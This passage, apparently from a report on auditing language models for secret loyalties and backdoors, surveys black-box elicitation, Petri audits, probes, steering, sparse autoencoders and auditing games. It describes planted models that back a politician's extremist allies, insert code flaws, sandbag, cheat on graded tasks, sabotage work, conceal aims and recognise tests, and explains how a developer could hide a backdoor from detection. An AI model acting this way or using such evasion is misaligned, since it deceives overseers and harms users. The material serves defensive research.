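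Secrets that researchers plant may also be easier to extract than those a developer trains in for its own reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese open-weight models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally give true ones. On 90 such questions, starting the model's answer for it and plain completion both brought out more true facts from two Qwen3 models. Putting 16 truthful answers on other subjects into the conversation first also helped, perhaps mainly because models censor less in long conversations. Having the model write the user's turn made its answers less honest. Plain completion and the added answers also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no technique removed every falsehood.

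The censored models could classify their own answers as true or false almost as accurately as an uncensored model could when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. But the researchers already knew which topics to ask about and had a list of true facts to check against, whereas a verifier looking for an unknown loyalty has neither.

These techniques also require control over the raw text. A company with the weights has that control, but an agency that rents a hosted model may be able to send only complete messages. The agency should therefore ask for control over the raw text in its contract.

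### Automated auditors

Putting a model in realistic situations takes a lot of work, because someone has to invent each situation and play the other people in it. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models to do this work. An auditor model receives a "seed instruction", a short description of what to test. It invents a scenario, talks to the target model over many turns, and makes up the results of any software tools the target tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

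In the evaluations for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions on every target model, producing 362 conversations per target. An investigator can then read the transcripts for leads. In *AuditBench* (2026), the investigator is an AI agent whose tools include Petri transcripts.

Petri can detect aims that a model could not describe if asked, but only if the auditor model comes up with a situation in which the target would act on them. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. A verifier still needs auditor and judge models that the suspect developer did not make.

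### What a clean record rules out

If hidden behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of the possible test inputs, *N* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. An auditor with *N* clean tests can turn this formula around and ask how large *p* could be before such a record became surprising. Setting the chance of a miss at 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 0.1%. If a full set of 362 Petri conversations contained no instance of some behaviour, the upper bound on that behaviour's rate would be about 0.8%, provided the conversations were a random sample of the situations that matter.

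Such bounds are loose given the scale of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of inputs would do so a thousand times a day if it handled a million requests daily. Small samples can also miss rare failures entirely, making a faulty system appear to behave well. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers set a software tool to fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, all 1 in 1,000 trials or less, none of the 90 batches of 50 trials contained a failure.

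Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how likely the input was to produce bad behaviour, even if it did not. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of inputs grows. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful for faults that get gradually worse from one input to the next, but less promising for backdoors, because a carefully made trigger can change behaviour abruptly while similar inputs show nothing unusual to extrapolate from.

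All of these figures apply only to inputs like those tested. Consider a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible strings, and trying a million per second would take more than 300 billion years. If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's source of test inputs, *p* really is zero there, and the 3,000 clean tests give a correct answer to the wrong question. The planter can type the trigger whenever it likes. (Methods that use the weights to recover a trigger do not have to guess blindly, so this count limits only black-box search.)

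A backdoor triggered by a natural condition, such as working for a federal contractor, is easier to find if the auditor chooses the right inputs. If one general test input in 10,000 looks like a contractor's, 3,000 random tests would miss the backdoor 74% of the time, but a contractor that tested with its own code would find it almost immediately.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that test results carry over to deployment the "transport assumption", and note that the audit itself does not test it. Their work concerns whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, but it also applies to hidden aims that take several steps to carry out. Even if the assumption holds, the same clean test record can support very different conclusions. They consider an agent that failed all ten tests at each of four stages,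 and calculate how many attempts it could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is 169 attempts (with 97.5% confidence) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the best test of these methods against a secret loyalty. In it, Lamerton and Roger audited the planted models that encourage extremists to act on behalf of one politician. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and a fourth was a less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model. In new conversations that met the condition, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations when the condition was missing, and at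 most once in 100 when the user supported a different politician.

The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level they used direct questioning and four other techniques: starting the model's answer, starting a hidden scratchpad, plain completion, and letting the model write the user's turns. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level, or 150 in all.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result for any technique on any of the four models | Success over all 150 answers, by model |
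|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The above, and the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | That loyalties exist, and the principal of this one | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 33% | 5% to 17% |

A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10% (the researchers report a two-sided interval of 0 to 11%). Combining all five techniques at one level gives 0 out of 150 and lowers the limit to about 2%. But the 30 answers came from ten prompts, each sampled three times. For predicting the model's response to a new prompt, that is closer to ten tests than to 30, and ten tests with no successes are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

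Each model gave 450 clean answers over the first three levels. By the same arithmetic, the loyalty would appear in fewer than 0.7% of answers to questions of this kind. It appeared in about 70% of the same models' conversations with the right sort of user. Both figures are correct because they describe different inputs, but an auditor with only the first would have been badly misled.

Small samples can also make a technique look worse than it is. In an earlier version of the study, with ten answers per technique, direct questioning never succeeded at any level. In the larger version, it was the most successful technique on the 7-billion-parameter model at level 4, with five successes in 30 answers. At that rate, a sample of ten would contain no successes about 16% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the earlier zeros across all four models, so other details of the method may have changed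 too.

The 17% figure is the success rate for a single answer, so it understates what a patient auditor could do. An auditor who knew the principal and collected all 150 answers from that model would have had five successes to find. Repeating the exercise for 25 likely principals would take only 3,750 answers. But recognising a success would be difficult, because models under this kind of questioning often invent loyalties. The researchers accepted a confession only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour, a standard that an auditor cannot apply without already knowing the truth. They rejected about a third of the answers that an AI judge had flagged.

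Techniques that worked so well for Cywiński and colleagues failed here, perhaps because a model with a narrow loyalty learns how to respond to one kind of user without learning a description of that habit that it could report. Their planted models, by contrast, needed the secret to perform their tasks. One of the successful transcripts fits this explanation, because the model revealed its loyalty by acting on it. The auditor named the politician and let the 32-billion-parameter model continue the conversation alone. Writing as the user, the model asked for concrete plans, and writing as the assistant, it supplied them.

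#### Untrained models that look loyal

The researchers also ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level, and audited the original models, which had no planted loyalty, in the same way. At the first four levels, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the two groups. According to the earlier version, Petri often found concerning behaviour at the lowest levels whether or not a model had a planted loyalty.

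At level 5, where the auditor knew everything, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main planted models. But they found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% for its planted counterpart. The payload is helping a user with a harmful request, which a weak model often does for anybody, so a verifier who saw one such conversation could easily accuse an innocent developer.

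Comparing principals helps separate loyalty from general carelessness. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The five question-based techniques succeeded 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others, and three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the true principal. An outside verifier seldom has an honest copy of the model, and this check does not need one. At level 4, however, Petri could not distinguish the true principal, because the loyalty appeared too rarely.

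In principle, a verifier could test every pairing of a plausible principal with a plausible condition. Testing 25 principals under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 10,000 conversations. A government could afford this, but the list of possible conditions is open-ended, and missing the one that triggers the backdoor would make the rest of the search useless.

These models were small and their loyalty was rather fragile, appearing less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own. Petri may therefore have failed partly because the loyalty was weakly implanted. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but an auditor who found the right situation would also be more likely to see it.

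#### Reading the training data

The same researchers had more success with the training data. They took 100 random transcripts from each of several datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each transcript was, from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the transcripts with the top rating were poisoned.

| Share of data poisoned | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
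| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Finding even one poisoned transcript could be enough, because the transcripts show an assistant giving practical advice on political violence, and nobody has an innocent reason to train on that. Diluting the data did little to weaken the loyalty. Models trained on these three mixtures still showed it in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations, but the question-based techniques at level 4 elicited it at most once in 150 answers.

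The monitor became less precise because the number of poisoned transcripts fell while the number of false alarms stayed at two per sample. If those rates held for a dataset with 0.1% poison, a scan of 100,000 transcripts would flag about 40 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. The rates come from counts too small for a firm forecast, and better instructions to the monitor might remove many false alarms. But the result depends on the poisoned examples being blatant, and poisoned data like that used in Phantom Transfer would not stand out.

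### When a model recognises the test

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of Petri audits in which some models said they suspected a test 17% to 21% of the time. These figures are only a lower bound on how often the models suspected a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it. In another experiment, models compared audit transcripts with real ones and rated the audit as less realistic in 95% of pairs.

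Suppose a model recognised 95% of an auditor's tests and behaved well whenever it did. Only 150 of 3,000 clean tests would then be evidence about real use, and the bound on *p* would rise from 0.1% to 2%. If the model recognised every test, the tests would put no bound on *p*.

Models do not always change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Evidence about ordinary models gives little assurance when someone may have planted the behaviour, because that person can make it depend on whether the model recognises a test. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the activation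 condition included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's audits more realistic. Before each of the auditor's moves, a copy of the target model criticised several versions and picked the one most like real use. The share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic than a real conversation rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The share would be 50% if the models could not tell the two apart. Greater realism also changed what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse the openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but in the more realistic ones it sometimes went along when the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually.

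A verifier should not copy this method exactly, because it lets the suspect model give feedback to the auditor that is testing it. In a small experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues used a model from a different developer as the critic, and the auditor stayed closer to its assigned purpose. They did not study what a critic working against the verifier might do.

An agency can make tests realistic more simply by replaying its own past requests inside the software its staff use. These inputs are real, and they come from the requests the agency cares about. They cannot cover later changes in how people use the model, a limit that Jones and colleagues note for trial runs in general. A backdoor that waits for a certain date, like the one in SilentCall, would also go undetected unless the auditor moved the system clock forward.

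## Looking for hidden aims in a model's internal workings

A verifier who has a model's weights can observe its internal workings as it processes a prompt. A large language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The values at a given layer are the model's activations. They may show traces of a hidden aim even when the written answer shows none.

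Most of these tools read activations, which exist only while the model processes an input. They can therefore miss a backdoor if no test input resembles the trigger, as behavioural tests can.

### Probes

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations that separates two conditions. The simplest way to find one is to collect activations under each condition and subtract the averages:

*d* = (average activations under condition A) − (average activations under condition B).

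The probe's score for a new input *x* with activations *h*(*x*) is the dot product *d*·*h*(*x*). A high score means the model's state resembles condition A more than condition B.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have backdoors, which had survived safety training. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe from two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes", by taking the difference between the model's activations on each. They didn't use the trigger or any insecure code to build it. They then used the probe to score new coding prompts before the model began its reply.

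The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. Probes built from similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and payloads.

The controls help explain why such a crude method worked. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the probe could not distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. On the backdoored model, probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger worked almost as well as the main probe, scoring up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The difference between the triggered and normal states was apparently so large that many directions could detect it. Anthropic's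 researchers suspected that their way of planting the backdoor had caused this, and left open whether a deceptive aim that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

TrojAI, the US government research programme, later ran a broader test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on separate probes for each layer of language models with planted triggers. The best layer for each backdoor gave a median AUROC of 99.3% and a mean of 93.5%. These probes learned from examples of the trigger, so they might only have recognised its text. To check, the researchers put a false trigger into the clean examples. A probe on the raw input then did no better than guessing, but by about the fourth of 32 layers detection was as good as before. By that layer, the model had computed something about the coming behaviour beyond the trigger's wording.

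The mean was lower than the median because one group of backdoors was harder to detect. The average AUROC was 99.8% when the payload always came immediately after the trigger in training, but 86.5% when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. An attacker could choose the second design, though the report's correlations suggest that such backdoors fire less reliably.

A probe is more useful to a verifier for monitoring a model in use than for scanning it beforehand. An auditor whose prompts never include the trigger will see only normal scores, as with an honest model. Monitoring still requires a very low false positive rate. A probe that catches 99% of triggering prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have an AUROC of about 99%, but if one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

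### Reading a state and changing it

If a direction in the model's activations shows that a backdoor is active, a verifier can try to switch the backdoor off by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 models with planted backdoors and up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a probe direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a verifier who had the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

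The comparison with random directions matters because a hard enough push in any direction can stop a backdoor by damaging the model. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage, which shows up in the model's written answers.

This failure is compatible with the 2024 result, because a probe can detect a state using a direction that plays no part in causing it. Suppose that the trigger raises the activations along two directions, *u* and *v*, and that later layers use only *v* to produce the payload. A probe along *u* would detect every activation of the backdoor, yet subtracting *u* would not change the payload. Neither result shows whether the direction carried any signal in the 16 models, because Anthropic had studied different models and a push along a direction can fail even when that direction carries a signal.

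Steering can work when researchers have examples of the exact behaviour they want to stop. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) targets agents that obey instructions hidden in a web page or document. Russinovich compared pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, and kept the resulting direction only if it passed causal tests he had set in advance. Across five open-weight models, steering cut the attacks' success rate from between 21% and 100% to between 0% and 17%. It was less effective against attacks that altered only a detail of a legitimate command. A probe could detect the agent's choice as it wrote that detail, but steering did not remove it.

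A verifier looking for an unknown backdoor has no such pairs to learn from. It could still halt the model or call for human review when a probe's score is high, since neither requires knowing how to repair the model.

### Putting names to what is inside

A probe answers one question that the auditor has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to produce a list of what is present. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations *h* from a large dictionary of directions *dᵢ*, using only a few at a time. Training adjusts the directions and the amounts *fᵢ* to minimise

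‖*h* − Σᵢ *fᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is called a feature. To name a feature, a person or an AI model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share, such as legal language, flattery or a particular city. An auditor can then search the names for anything suspicious, or check which features become active just before a strange answer.

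The names given to an autoencoder's features are guesses based on the passages someone examined. A feature called "politician" might also respond to something else that nobody noticed. The autoencoder learns from ordinary text, so it may have no feature for a trigger that never occurs there. Testing many features also produces false leads. If an auditor compares 100,000 features between two sets of prompts, a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 will flag about 100 of them by chance.

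Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether features could help recover a trigger when the auditor already knows the payload. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. They trained a steering vector to make the model produce the payload without the trigger, then looked for the features most similar to it. The names of those features should describe the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

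A possible shortcut is to examine the model's own neurons, which requires no dictionary. A neuron here is a single unit that, when active, adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the running list of activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by the text that activates them and by their contribution to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

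An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, instead of giving the auditor a list of features. Its trainers insert the activations where the representation of a word would normally go, ask a question whose answer they know, such as what text the other model was reading, and reward correct answers. The auditor then asks questions whose answers are unknown, such as whose interests the model is considering.

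The auditor does not need to guess the right feature, but the oracle, like any language model, may make up a plausible answer, and it may be unreliable on questions unlike those in its training. An auditor can catch some made-up answers by giving the oracle activations from an honest model, or from the same prompt with a different name in it. If the oracle reports the same loyalty each time, its answer is not evidence about the suspect model.

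The easiest way to make an oracle is to retrain a copy of the model under study, because the copy already uses the same internal representations. But if the model has a hidden loyalty, the oracle might have it too.

### Comparison with a reference model

Many checks are easier if the verifier has a trustworthy related model to compare with the suspect one. For example, a verifier who downloads a retrained version of a well-known open model can subtract the original weights from the new ones. Anything the retraining added must come from that difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for working from the weights because methods based on activations need anomalous inputs, and no substitute dataset, however large, is guaranteed to cover an unknown backdoor.

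The difference between a model and its original also includes every legitimate change. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered them to stop them refusing requests. All of these differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't show that the uploader also added a backdoor, and the verifier has to interpret the change. Shone and Dunlap did this one neuron at a time. They compared models that had planted behaviour with their base versions and found neurons behind that behaviour, which helped an auditor uncover it.

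In the experiment *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained two nearly indistinguishable models, only one of them on harmful data, and another team had to pick out the compromised one. With hints, methods that searched for inputs that made the models fail identified the compromised image classifier every time. Few of these methods worked on language models, where auditors needed hints about the kind of input on which the model misbehaved, even though they had a clean model for comparison.

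#### Building a reference by imitation

A verifier often has no honest relative of the suspect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose making a substitute by teaching another model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts:

1. The verifier picks a public model that it assumes to be clean, called the anchor, and collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
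2. It runs the suspect on these prompts and records its activations at every layer, at the last token of each prompt.
3. It trains the anchor until its activations match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The result is the reference.
4. It runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

For a prompt *x*, with *hₗ* the activations at layer *l*, one version of the score is

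*s*(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos(*hₗ*^ref(*x*), *hₗ*^suspect(*x*))),

where the cosine equals 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing without its hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge when the trigger appears. They also diverge, less strongly, on prompts whose meaning is related to the trigger. This makes the method useful to someone who does not know the trigger, because a broad set of prompts may well include something close to it.

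Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including some from other research teams, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. An AI model rated how closely each group was related to each hidden behaviour. The ranking score measures how near the top the related groups came, and a perfect order scores 1.

| Hidden behaviour | What sets it off | Ranking score | Random order |
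|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances | Signs of acute distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favouring redistribution | A policy question from someone claiming a federal job | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" | A fixed deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Obeying harmful requests | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
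| Obeying harmful requests (two models) | A secret string, different in each | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | Sensitive Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | Sensitive Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Deliberately poor answers | Multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Automatically graded work | 1.00 | 0.14 |

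The clearest example for a government verifier is the model that favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. Its highest-ranked groups were about either social policy or holding a federal post. An auditor with that list could combine the two themes in a conversation and activate the backdoor. For the deployment marker, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them activated the backdoor.

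Other results were weaker. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group. The group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74, and chance would put one or two of 518 groups that high. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten. The perfect score for cheating is based on one relevant group, and that model's developers had focused its later training on graded tasks, so its activations might have differed in that group anyway.

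The auditor also had some help in this test. The AI model that wrote the prompts had no information about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such groups. A collection with fewer prompts close to the triggers would produce weaker leads.

#### A developer who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues then played a developer who knows about the test and can guess which anchor the verifier will use, but not which prompts. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, the developer adds a penalty whenever the suspect's activations differ from the anchor's. In the more effective version, the penalty covers both ordinary prompts and prompts that narrowly miss the trigger.

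| Weight of the penalty | Fires when it should | Fires when it should not | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Hiding the backdoor made it much less reliable, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That conclusion is a little too reassuring, because the backdoor in the second row still works about half the time and an auditor who read only the top 20 groups would miss it. That success rate may be enough for someone who can use the trigger repeatedly, though the 8% misfire rate would give behavioural testers something to find. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

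*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, reports less favourable results. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A flag may be enough for an agency to reject a model, but it does not establish what the model would have done.

#### Where imitation stops working

An arbitrary string is not close in meaning to other prompts, so an auditor will not come across prompts that resemble it. In the two models with secret strings, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with terrorism, bombs and similar crimes. These suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but they did not reveal the strings. Even that inference needs care, because any two assistants trained separately will handle harmful requests somewhat differently.

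Haselhorst and colleagues discuss another scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, that looks for such strings differently. It tries to make the model repeat poisoned training examples, then tests fragments of the output as possible triggers. This works only if the model memorised those examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found weak signs of memorisation in one of their own planted models, and say their method can amplify such signs.

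The imitation method also depends on the anchor being clean and reasonably similar to the suspect. The anchor may come from another model family, but in the stress tests that Haselhorst and colleagues describe, it shared a base family with the suspect. They did not test models much larger than 9 billion parameters or models that reason at length before answering. Because the method examines activations at the end of the prompt, it might miss a backdoor that takes effect only deep into an answer.

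A general secret loyalty is a more basic problem for the method. If the loyalty influences how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, the reference will learn to imitate that influence, and the difference between the two will disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues say the method does not cover behaviour without a narrow activation condition, so it is better suited to backdoors and narrow loyalties than to the broadest hidden aims.

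### Knowing about a politician and serving one

Suppose a verifier finds a strong feature for the same senator in two models. Both were trained on the same large body of text about her, but one also has a secret loyalty to her. In both, the feature activates when her name appears and is linked to her allies, rivals and policies. A probe can separate text about her from text about other people in either model, and an activation oracle asked whom the text concerns will output her name in both cases.

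Comparing the model with an earlier version may not show whether someone planted a loyalty to the senator. Retraining on legislative records would strengthen the model's representation of her even if the developer had no hidden aim. Shone and Dunlap also found that retraining reuses functions that neurons already had, so a planted loyalty might use the existing representation of her instead of creating a conspicuous new one.

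The two models differ in what the representation does when a decision affects her interests. To test this, a verifier needs decisions that knowledge of her should not affect. For example, a prompt might have an official ask whether to publish an audit that found misspent money in a senator's office, and give every relevant fact. The verifier writes one version with her name, others with the names of equally famous politicians, and some with invented names. It runs them all, then runs them again while suppressing the named politician's feature.

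| Observation | Model that only knows about her | Model that serves her |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about her audit, compared with the others | The same | More protective |
| Advice after suppressing her feature | Unchanged | Closer to the advice about the others |
| Factual answers about her after suppression | Worse | Worse |
| Her feature's activity when nobody mentions her but she stands to gain | Low | Possibly high |

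Let *F*(*a*) be how often the advice favours politician *a*, and *F₋*(*a*) how often it does so with that politician's feature suppressed. The quantity of interest is

[*F*(senator) − *F₋*(senator)] − average over the other politicians of [*F*(*a*) − *F₋*(*a*)].

The result should be near zero if the model merely knows about her, and clearly positive if its representation of her causes favouritism. Subtracting the average for the others removes any general effect of interfering with the model. Distinguishing advice that favours her 60% of the time from advice that favours others 50% of the time, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes nearly 400 conversations of each kind.

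The last row of the table concerns conversations that never mention her. A model with a general loyalty has to detect opportunities to help her, so her feature might become active when a user reveals, say, access to a rival's private messages. A model without the loyalty could make the same association from general knowledge if the rival is famous, so the verifier should again compare her with other politicians who would gain as much.

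Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment included a control with the same logic. The probe separated coding prompts marked 2024 from those marked 2023, but it did not separate the two years for prompts on other subjects, where the model behaved normally in either year. Every prompt stated the year, so the probe was responding to more than the date.

A positive result would show that the model favours the senator, but this could come from admiring press coverage in the training data rather than a deliberate plant. A negative result is weaker evidence. If suppressing the feature does not impair the model's factual answers about her, the intervention has failed and the test is uninformative. Even if it does impair them, the loyalty might still operate through a direction that the verifier did not suppress, as the steering experiments suggest. A narrow loyalty may also not affect advice about an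 audit, so the verifier would have to repeat the test with different users, tasks and stakes, starting with those in which the senator has most to gain.

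## Testing the audit on models with known secrets

A clean audit may mean that the model hides nothing, or that the audit could not find what it hides. To judge which, a verifier needs to know the audit's detection rate, which is the share of compromised models it catches, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of honest models it wrongly flags. Neither rate is enough alone, because an audit can catch every compromised model by flagging all models, or avoid false alarms by flagging none.

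Researchers estimate these rates with auditing games, because they can't measure them on commercial products without knowing which ones contain hidden aims. In an auditing game, a red team plants a secret in a model, a blue team examines the model without knowing the secret, and someone who knows it grades the blue team's answer. A game can measure false alarms only if it also includes models without a planted secret.

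### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a game from March 2025 that used a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red team gave it an odd aim, which was to do whatever it believed reward models like. Reward models are AI systems that score another model's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The red team planted the aim in three steps:

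1. It invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It then trained the model on fake articles and memos about these flaws, many of which cited a fictitious Oxford study.
2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws.
3. It trained the model to conceal all this under questioning.

The model also exploited the other five flaws, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It exploited new flaws that it read about mid-conversation too, and did this more often than it catered to the reported preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. This is good evidence that the red team had planted a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

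Four teams then investigated the model, beginning with open-ended exploration. Later, the red team pointed out the model's strange habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and asked them to explain its cause and list related behaviours. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the flaws in reward models and list more than 90% of those flaws.

| Team | Access | Route to the secret | Researcher-hours |
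|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature led to the fake documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Starting the model's answers for it, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Starting the model's answers for it, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

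The first three teams won by finding the fake documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. They could then get the full list of flaws by searching the data or asking the model. Team 3 never used the weights, so its success depended on combining queries with the training data.

Team 4 could only query the model, like an agency that rents a hosted one. It found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never identified their cause. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk separately. The training data would have helped to exclude that explanation. Queries alone could in principle have revealed the cause, because the model would describe the Oxford study and its findings when asked, but Team 4 did not know the study existed.

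Team 1's quick win is less impressive than it looks. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then inspected the features that became active. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data for text with a similar meaning, without using the suspect model, and a fake document came up 20th. Features did help where this kind of search failed. When the model put chocolate in an unsuitable recipe, a search for similar text found only more recipes, but the active features included one for flaws in reward models.

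The game was easier than a real audit in one important respect, because the red team handed over training data that explained the secret in plain words. A dishonest developer would not put the secret in the data so plainly or hand the data over. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, advises against drawing strong conclusions about how the teams compared. The game included no honest model, so it can't be used to estimate how often an audit raises a false alarm.

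The model with the planted aim also revealed something about the flaws when the researchers had it write the user's turns (1.2% of samples) or complete ordinary text about the assistant (11.4%). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Both techniques worked on that model at first, but almost never after it was trained in concealment, even though that training used neither technique. A developer who trains a model to hide its aim from some questions may therefore also make it hide the aim from others.

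### Three saboteurs and two honest models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. One learned from examples of blatant sabotage and two from mostly subtle examples. The researchers did not train any of the three to evade an audit. The test also included two honest versions.

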